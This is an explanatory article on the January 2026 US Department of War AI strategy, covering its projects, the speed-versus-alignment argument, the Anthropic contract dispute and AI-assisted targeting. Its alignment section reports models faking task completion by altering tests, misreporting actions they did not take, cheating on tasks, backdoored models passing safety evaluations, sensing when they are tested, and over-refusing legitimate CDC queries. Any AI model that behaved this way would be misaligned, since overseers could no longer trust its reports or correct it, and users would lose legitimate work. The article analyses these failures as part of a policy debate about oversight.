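# Hegseth's January 2026 Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War

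## The memorandum and its seven projects

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) is a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", set up seven projects to lead the change, and gave officials deadlines of 30 days to six months. He also told them to accept, for the sake of speed, the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI models that do not quite do what their developers and users intend. He required contracts for AI services to let the military put the models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused that term, and the dispute went to court.

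The memorandum is an internal order from Hegseth to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the heads of defense agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a given region or field of warfare). It is not a statute, so a later secretary could withdraw it, and it affects companies only through what the department buys and on what terms. Hegseth opens by citing Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025. That executive order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance", and the strategy is meant as the military's part of that policy.

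The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025, and the memorandum uses the newer name. Many journalists still write "Defense Department" or "the Pentagon."

### Companion orders and predecessors

Hegseth announced the strategy on 12 January in a speech at SpaceX's factory in Brownsville, Texas. The Pentagon released the text that evening with two other memoranda, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. Some outlets therefore say it was signed on 12 January. But the document is stamped 9 January, and the law firm Holland & Knight dates all three memoranda to that day in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

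One of the companion orders breaks up Advana, a data platform that the Pentagon's comptroller started in 2019 to make incompatible databases fit for an audit. Officials found so many other uses for Advana that it strained under the load. Hegseth split it into a financial management branch, an applications team, and a "War Data Platform" that should give standardized access to the department's data to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with several steps. The other companion order makes Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and a former Uber executive, the department's only chief technology officer. It also replaces three overlapping oversight bodies with a single group under Michael.

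Michael also controls the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which has to carry out most of the strategy. The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. When Michael took it over in August 2025, some analysts warned that AI would get lost in the bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the opposite had happened and the office could now move faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint AI Center, one of the CDAO's forerunners, was less sure, and his successor at the center agreed with him. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the logic of the reorganization but expected friction between offices whose roles had become blurred, and he wondered which office a company with a good idea should now approach.

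Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted Hegseth's strategy as the third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a Responsible AI strategy. Hicks called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and rejected the idea that a single ethics review before purchase could achieve it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes Hegseth's memorandum as a complete shift "from principles to timelines".

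That is a fair description of the text, which has a deadline on almost every page. Defense One's headline slightly overstates the memorandum's position. Hegseth does not restate the 2020 principles, but he does not repeal them either. He uses the phrase "Responsible AI" in only one paragraph, which deals with ideological bias in models and vendors' limits on military use. He also tells the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new order. It is hard to tell from the memorandum alone how much of the older policy survives that instruction.

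### What "AI-first" means

The memorandum's closing section defines becoming AI-first as rebuilding existing routines rather than adding AI to them. Officials have to ask how those routines would look "if current AI technology existed when they were created", and then rebuild them that way. Hegseth applies this to both office procedures and combat tactics.

An Army example shows how demanding the definition is. The XVIII Airborne Corps had to write operations orders (a headquarters' instructions to its subordinate units) for US Southern Command's region. An unnamed Pentagon official said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) that this usually takes nine to 12 months. With generative AI, the corps did it in about six weeks.

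If the figures are right, the saving is large, but it probably does not meet Hegseth's definition. In the official's account, the staff produced the same kind of document for the same readers, only sooner. A corps rarely writes such an order because the writing takes most of a year, and a redesign would start with that constraint. Once a draft takes days, a headquarters could keep several plans for the same contingency up to date and reissue one division's part whenever the intelligence changed, while officers spent their time checking the plans and choosing between them. Nothing in the official's account suggests that the corps went that far. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a plainer case of AI added to an old task, since the task is still to write a report for Congress.

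### How a pace-setting project works

Hegseth intends to force the change through seven "pace-setting projects". Each has one accountable leader and a sponsoring organization elsewhere in the department. The leader must show progress every month to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, and to Michael. A "transition-partner user", in practice a unit that might take the system over, must give the first demonstration of each project's system within six months. The CDAO measures how fast each project deploys and updates its systems. It must also make whatever the projects build along the way, such as data connections or computing infrastructure, immediately available to the rest of the department.

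Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven, and the CDAO ranks this larger group by speed and impact. The memorandum contains no budget figure, but Hegseth says that future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.

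The memorandum counts its deadlines from the date of signing, which gives these calendar dates:

| Time allowed | Date in 2026 | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 February | Each component names at least three projects to follow the seven; components send the CDAO catalogs of their data; service chiefs and combatant commanders each appoint an AI integration lead |
| 60 days | 10 March | Each component submits a plan for hiring and developing AI talent |
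| 90 days | 9 April | The CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| 180 days | 8 July | The acquisition under secretary puts "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services |
| Six months | 9 July | Each pace-setting project holds its first demonstration with a user |

Most of these items are internal paperwork, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the offices met the dates. The last one is easier to check. By 9 July, GenAI.mil had been running for seven months, the department had launched Agent Network, and the CDAO had scheduled a field trial for Swarm Forge in late June. No public demonstration of the other four projects is known. Secrecy may partly explain this, since the memorandum has a classified annex and two of the four projects concern intelligence.

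### Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry

Hegseth groups three of the projects under warfighting. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. So far it has focused on drones. In its call for proposals, the CDAO admits that the United States lacks both the stock of cheap robotic systems and the doctrine to use them in large numbers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* describes the call in detail.

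The remedy is a series of quarterly field trials called Crucibles. A competing team must fly at least four drones at once, and the software has to coordinate aircraft from different manufacturers. The swarm should complete a whole mission autonomously, either surveillance or finding, fixing and "finishing" a target. It should keep working when an enemy jams GPS or destroys one of the drones. The CDAO wants tested packages of aircraft, software and tactics that an operational unit can take over within 90 days.

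The call for proposals requires both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command". These can coexist if, for example, a person approves an attack and the software handles the flying and the division of labor. But DefenseScoop reports no rule that fixes the step at which the person decides, which is the most important detail for a swarm that runs from search to strike by itself.

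Companies sent in a record 133 submissions. The CDAO chose 25 companies for Crucible 2, scheduled for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). They include established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and newer firms such as Shield AI and Helsing. Some were to demonstrate and others to observe, and all were to receive contracts to continue the work. No results of the trial have appeared publicly, so it is unclear whether any swarm passed or whether a unit has since received one of the 90-day packages.

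On 30 September Hegseth proposed a much larger effort in the same field, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Vincent obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's subject overlaps with Swarm Forge, but Vincent does not link the command to the January strategy, so it would be a mistake to count it among the strategy's results.

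Agent Network is the project for command staffs. The memorandum describes AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department announced the launch by late June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project's partners are the US commands for the Pacific, for Europe and for Central and South America. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds".

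Of everything the department has announced, Agent Network comes closest to the memorandum's definition of AI-first. It searches continuously and offers options without being asked, whereas in ordinary staff work analysts look for an answer after a commander asks a question. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement gives no figures for accuracy, errors or how long a commander takes to review an option. The review time would be especially useful to know, because a system that produces options in seconds puts pressure on the person who has to judge them.

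Agent Network builds on the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's digital map and control platform for military operations, and on technology from a smaller firm called Lumbra. Maven was already in use in every combatant command by March, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported, and Feinberg was making it a "program of record", which gives it a stable budget. Agent Network therefore started with software that was already installed and users who knew it, which probably explains part of its quick launch. This also makes it harder to separate what the January strategy achieved from what Maven would have done anyway. No open call for proposals has turned up, and the launch announcement only names the two contractors.

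Ender's Foundry takes its name from Orson Scott Card's science fiction novel *Ender's Game*, whose hero trains in simulated battles. The project aims to use AI to improve simulation and to speed up the exchange of information among weapons developers, the units that use the weapons, and simulations. The simulator would incorporate lessons from the field, and developers would receive its results. Mapes mentioned testing as a further use in his Federal News Network interview. The public record includes no call for proposals, contractor or result.

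### Open Arsenal and Project Grant

The two intelligence projects are the most obscure. Open Arsenal is meant to speed up the path from technical intelligence, the study of foreign military equipment, to a usable capability, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". That is implausible if it means designing and building new weapons such as missiles. Breaking Defense offered a more sensible reading, in which engineers could quickly update the software and data files of existing weapons to counter a new enemy radar once analysts discover how it works. That work could conceivably take hours. The only public activity connected with Open Arsenal is a Navy hackathon in San Diego from 16 to 19 June, at which military personnel and commercial developers were to build working software. The CDAO promoted it as support for Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents.

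Project Grant has the vaguest description of the seven. Hegseth wants to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This may mean using AI to help planners decide which deployments or exercises worry an adversary and then measure the reaction, but this is a guess, and officials have confirmed no details. Mapes repeated the memorandum's sentence in his interview months later, and the CDAO repeats it on its website. It remains unknown whether the project has a product or a public purpose.

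### Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil

The last two projects concern the department's everyday work. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building AI agents and using them in offices, but no playbook has appeared in public. At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that the department was now looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and how to map the work they would do (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That sounds like an early stage. Earlier in the year, a senior official said that staff had already created 100,000 agents with the tools on GenAI.mil.

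GenAI.mil, the most visible of the seven projects, is an internal platform that gives the department's three million military, civilian and contract personnel access to commercial AI models. The department opened it in December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum. It began with Google's Gemini, and the CDAO cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have adopted it as their preferred AI system for general use.

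In January, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* named Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as examples of what GenAI.mil would provide. Grok joined the platform only on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). This was slow for a strategy that aims to put new models into service within 30 days of their public release.

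Hegseth also promised the models "at all classification levels". On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for work on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the Washington Examiner that access to such systems was "long overdue". Yet in late September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still described bringing frontier models, the most capable on the market, to the secret and top secret networks as a future step.

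The number of users grew quickly at first. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump's second term began. By 4 May 2026, more than 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil. Hale gave a figure of 1.5 million on 20 June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July. On 22 September, Mazol also gave the total as 1.7 million. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures conflict, because the platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the two officials may have counted different things, such as people and accounts.

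Mazol estimates that about half a million people use the platform nearly every day, which would be one in six of the department's personnel. This figure is a better measure of adoption than the total, which includes anyone who has tried GenAI.mil once. Few employers as large as the department could have reached this level of use in ten months. Stanley told the same conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because the department and the industry lack the computing capacity to run it all. He wanted staff to use smaller models where those were good enough.

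None of these numbers measures military benefit. A clerk who summarizes emails every morning and a planner who catches a fatal error in a supply schedule both count as daily users. Officials' public evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotes about time saved. The most specific is that the XVIII Airborne Corps produced orders in six weeks instead of nine months, but this comes from one unnamed official, with no indication of whether the faster orders were as good. Hegseth told the CDAO to measure "mission impact" as well as usage and to let both guide future funding, but so far the department has published only usage figures.

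## Speed and the risk of imperfect alignment

Hegseth justifies the strategy's haste in one sentence of the Department of War memorandum, in which he tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not estimate either risk, define alignment, or distinguish a model that summarizes emails from one that ranks targets. Whether his claim is sensible depends a good deal on which failures he had in mind.

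### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

On the mildest reading, Hegseth means only that AI models make mistakes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark of how often models invent facts. Frontier models invented facts on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. HalluLens covered models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

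Mistakes of this kind can still be serious. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model. The military had already planned to intercept the ship by force before it called the operation off.

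A model can also refuse a task, or fail at it and report success. Hegseth clearly had refusals in mind in his January speech, when he promised not to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". An open refusal causes delay, but the user knows about it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes failures that are harder to notice. In tests on conversations like those of real users, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, sometimes made claims that its own written reasoning contradicted. It invented facts and citations, and it reported actions it had not taken. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, occasionally altered tests so that it seemed to have completed a coding task, even when instructed not to.

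Neither example comes from military work, where alignment may be even harder. CNAS points out that developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help with the use of force.

AI researchers usually reserve "misalignment" for a model that pursues something its users did not intend. CNAS gives the example of an agent that learned to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. Better capabilities fix ordinary unreliability, but they can make this sort of fault worse, since a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things gets better at finding them. Tests may also miss the fault until conditions change, as they constantly do in war.

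Hegseth's sentence is much easier to defend for plain mistakes that a user can catch than for faults that neither users nor testers can see.

### The 30-day rule and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He orders the CDAO to agree with vendors on a schedule that "enables" it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days, but the wording is a little looser, since it only requires the CDAO to make deployment possible in that time. An official who found a dangerous fault on day 25 could probably keep the old model without disobeying the order.

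Hegseth made the 30-day standard "a primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that wants three months of joint testing before each update is at a disadvantage against one that delivers at once. President Trump reinforced the standard on 5 June in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to ensure that it is and directed no money to the task.

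Hegseth also tells officials to "eliminate blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Taken literally, this means removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. His speech did not clarify which he meant. He said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account by Lopez.

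Michael sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute and escalate other obstacles to senior leaders. No internal board could release the armed forces from the Constitution or the law of war. One statute requires major weapons programs to finish initial operational testing before full-rate production, but it gives little protection here because a subscription to a commercial AI model is not a major weapons program. Most of the rules on testing AI are department policies, as is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the memorandum exempts none of them from waiver.

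The board has published no minutes, membership or list of waivers, so it is unclear how often it has met or whether it has ever waived a test. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon has cleared were "long overdue for removal", and they credit the board with starting the effort. But they name no individual waiver, and the 18 months of removals they describe began almost a year before the board existed.

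The rule that ties funding to usage and mission impact also favors speed. Inkstick published a complaint that the department measures success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability. The complaint overlooks the impact measure, although the department has so far released only usage figures. Usage is a decent measure of quality when people can see that a tool is bad and stop using it, but a poor one when a model's errors look convincing.

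The department has put some checks in writing since January. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires its components to verify that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and to keep monitoring it afterward. A human must also approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). This is good evidence against the charge in The Nation that the department is eliminating "virtually all of the controls" on new technology. But the instruction is not a statute either, so the board could waive it. The department also needs people to do the checking, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that its office for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI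 oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### A new model's first 30 days

Suppose that a vendor releases a new version of its model on day 0 and the CDAO fields it on day 30, for analysts who prepare target lists. The vendor's previous version already runs on the same secure network. The department has published no timetable for such a case, but a well-staffed team could perhaps manage this:

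| Days | Evaluation | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Install the model on a test network and read the developer's safety report | Technical faults, gaps in the developer's own testing |
| 3–7 | Run automated benchmarks on the old and new versions side by side | Invented facts, lost skills, new refusals |
| 7–17 | Let a "red team" attack the model as an enemy would | Planted text that can take control of the model |
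| 10–24 | Have analysts work through past cases with known answers | Errors that only an expert would notice |
| 24–30 | Complete the security approval, train users, release to a small group | Problems in everyday use |

This is a respectable program that would catch most common failures, but rare ones are harder to detect. If a model makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 flawless trials. At ten minutes of expert checking per trial, that is 500 hours, or a little over a week for ten analysts. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take the same ten people about three months. In a campaign against 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 13 mistakes.

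Some evaluations cannot be completed within the month. A large field exercise takes months to plan, and officers may begin to overtrust a model only after using it for a while. Tests can also miss faults. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared, and the models passed standard safety evaluations. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test. It misbehaved more when researchers suppressed that awareness.

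Testers could catch false reports like GPT-5's within the 30 days if they thought to compare the model's account of its work with the computer's logs, even when the work looked finished.

Hegseth's deadline runs from a model's public release, so a contract could give the department's testers more time simply by granting them access two months before release. He neither asks for this nor rules it out. An article in The Cipher Brief goes further by proposing that developers and the department design tests together, with scores for accuracy at a specific military task.

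### The argument for speed

Hegseth's argument has three premises: military AI is a race, speed of adoption decides it, and delay costs more than fielding flawed models.

There is good evidence of a rivalry. CNAS describes how China's army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. A critic in The Nation warns that American haste will accelerate the arms race. Hegseth in effect answers that commercial AI companies are already driving the race. He is largely right about the models, but governments still decide how quickly to connect them to weapons.

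The second premise is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. The war with Iran also counts against the premise if, as Arquilla (2026) concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, strategic air power failed there even with the help of AI.

Michael's defense is that the department has historically used too little AI and now needs to spread it quickly through the whole workforce, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), from the National Defense University. He is arguing for broad adoption as much as for speed, so he and his critics in *War on the Rocks* agree on more than one might expect. They disagree about whether training and evaluation can come later.

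Scharre (2026), an executive at CNAS, supports the strategy's focus on speed but calls it "a fallacy" that policies or worries about ethics are holding adoption back. He blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. If he is right, skipping evaluations would save little time. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil, which is a partial counterexample, though security testing differs from ethics review.

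The best argument for the third premise is that old models have flaws too. A unit that waits six months for a thoroughly tested model must use the old one in the meantime, or no AI at all. If the new model makes half as many errors, waiting does real harm. But newer models are not always better behaved. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were much more capable than earlier models but also unusually prone to cheating on tasks, and that later releases from both companies improved. Finding out whether a new release behaves better or worse requires testing, and the 30-day rule leaves less time for it.

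Haste can even slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has identified where it fails, and then they work around it. Annett and Giordano worry that competition makes institutions less patient with deep evaluation. Hegseth says officials should weigh such risks "as if we were at war", and armies at war do accept unfinished equipment. That reasoning is sound for a drone that may miss its target, but poor for an intelligence report that may start another war. Hegseth applies the same premise to all of the department's work. It probably holds for most office work, but probably fails where a single mistake can kill people or cannot be undone.

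### Claude and Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The largest test so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. How much Claude contributed to this is unclear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Maven has mostly relied on computer vision, which recognizes objects in images, and integrated frontier models only recently.

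All these figures measure output. The department has not said what share of the targets was correct, or how many of the system's suggestions officers rejected. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. It describes a 2019 case in which Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed near a US raid in Barisha, Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal error was in identifying the people in it.

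The worst known case from the Iran war is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February. Public reports attributed the strike to an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographic data. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, three Democratic senators cited the public reports when they asked Hegseth to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the strike and the false report about the Chinese ship (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

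These accounts don't show that Claude made the mistake. If the data were out of date, even a perfectly aligned model could have passed the error on. Shanahan, the retired general, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder reported that he also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. People in those jobs would have to check the output of a much faster system.

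The department routinely says that commanders make every decision, but IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* explains why this may not be enough. An analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, so the system has shaped the choice before anyone approves a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so each officer may have had much longer, but the department has not said how long.

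## The "any lawful use" clause and the objectivity test

Under the memorandum's heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose usage policies (the developer's contractual rules for customers) "may limit lawful military applications". He orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" by 9 April and standard "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services by 8 July.

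Neither the text of the clause nor that of the objectivity test is public. In his January speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Much therefore depends on how officials test for truth and what the law allows.

### The missing benchmarks

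Testers can compare a model's factual answers with a reference, and they can look for political slant by asking the same question about a Republican and a Democrat. Military judgments are harder to test because, as a commentator points out in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, it is unclear what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

Testers could use past crises to check how well a model judges intentions. They would ask it how likely a country was to attack, then compare the forecast with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. The test fails if the outcome was in the model's training data, which rules out most famous cases. It also doesn't work for target priorities,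 because the right ranking depends on what the commander wants to achieve.

The department has instead issued guidance on contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition officials templates for buying large language models. The templates implement President Trump's 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director had already told all agencies to apply the order.

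Tenaglia's templates list the documents vendors are to submit as proof of compliance. Harper mentions no benchmarks from the CDAO. Documents can show how a developer trained a model, but checking whether its answers are true requires tests, so the department has, at least publicly, replaced the measurement Hegseth ordered with paperwork. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and a benchmark built around that example could easily miss bias in the other direction.

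Civilian agencies follow the same order. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passes it on to the department's buyers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually, and the government may run automated tests for bias and truthfulness and suspend a model at any time.

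### What the clause changes

An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term in which a vendor agrees that the department may use its model for anything the law allows. It gives the department no new legal authority, since a company cannot permit the military to do what Congress forbids. The clause matters only for legal conduct that the vendor's usage policy would otherwise prohibit. Without the clause, such conduct would breach the contract, and the vendor could object or stop supplying the model.

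In fall 2025, before Hegseth signed the memorandum, the department told Anthropic it had to accept "all lawful uses" to join GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is unknown whether the acquisition office met its July deadline for a standard text.

GSA briefly proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. In March, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* included a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA dropped both terms in June after contractors objected, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June license covered only the purposes in each contract. The later changes Will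 lists do not include restoring either term. However, the final clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### Law, contract and trained refusals

People on both sides of the dispute talk about "guardrails", a word that covers quite different things:

| Limit | Who sets it | What happens at the limit | Effect of the clause |
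|---|---|---|---|
| Law and department policy | Congress, the courts and the president; the department writes its own policy | Officials who cross it risk lawsuits, investigations or discipline | None |
| Usage policy | The developer, in the contract | The vendor can object or end the agreement | Removes it |
| Trained refusals | The developer, while training the model | The model declines the task | None |

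A usage policy doesn't by itself stop a model from doing anything. The U.S. District Court found that Anthropic's policy for the department was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means, and that it could not see the department's prompts. Some developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor how a model is used and can block that use.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A plausible reason is that developers train commercial models to be wary of questions about dangerous pathogens, which a disease agency has to ask. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence.

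An "any lawful use" clause would not have helped the CDC, because a model can still decline to answer a question that the contract permits. The agency needed a differently trained or configured model, such as Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security work. Hegseth complained about refusals in his speech, but his memorandum orders a remedy only for usage policies.

### Data that the government can buy

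Data brokers sell records of Americans' movements, purchases and browsing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data that is for sale. Under that reading, its analysts may buy location records in bulk and search them, subject to the department's own privacy rules.

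The cost of labor once limited such searches. If an analyst needs an hour to work out from location records where one person sleeps, works and worships, doing the same for a million people would take about 500 working years. With enough computing power, an AI model could do it in days, and the law treats both searches much alike. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that AI expands surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

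A plain lawful-use clause would probably permit the million-person search if it served an authorized mission. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never passed it.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Officials last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2012 text, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a person after someone has switched it on.

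The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Developers must show in realistic tests that the weapon works as intended. Senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding, though some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles or drones. Anyone who uses the weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said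 little about which weapons have gone through the review. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strict it is.

A directive is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update this one and told him to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version is public, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A looser directive would let the department do more with those weapons under a lawful-use clause, without a new statute or contract.

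### Who should decide

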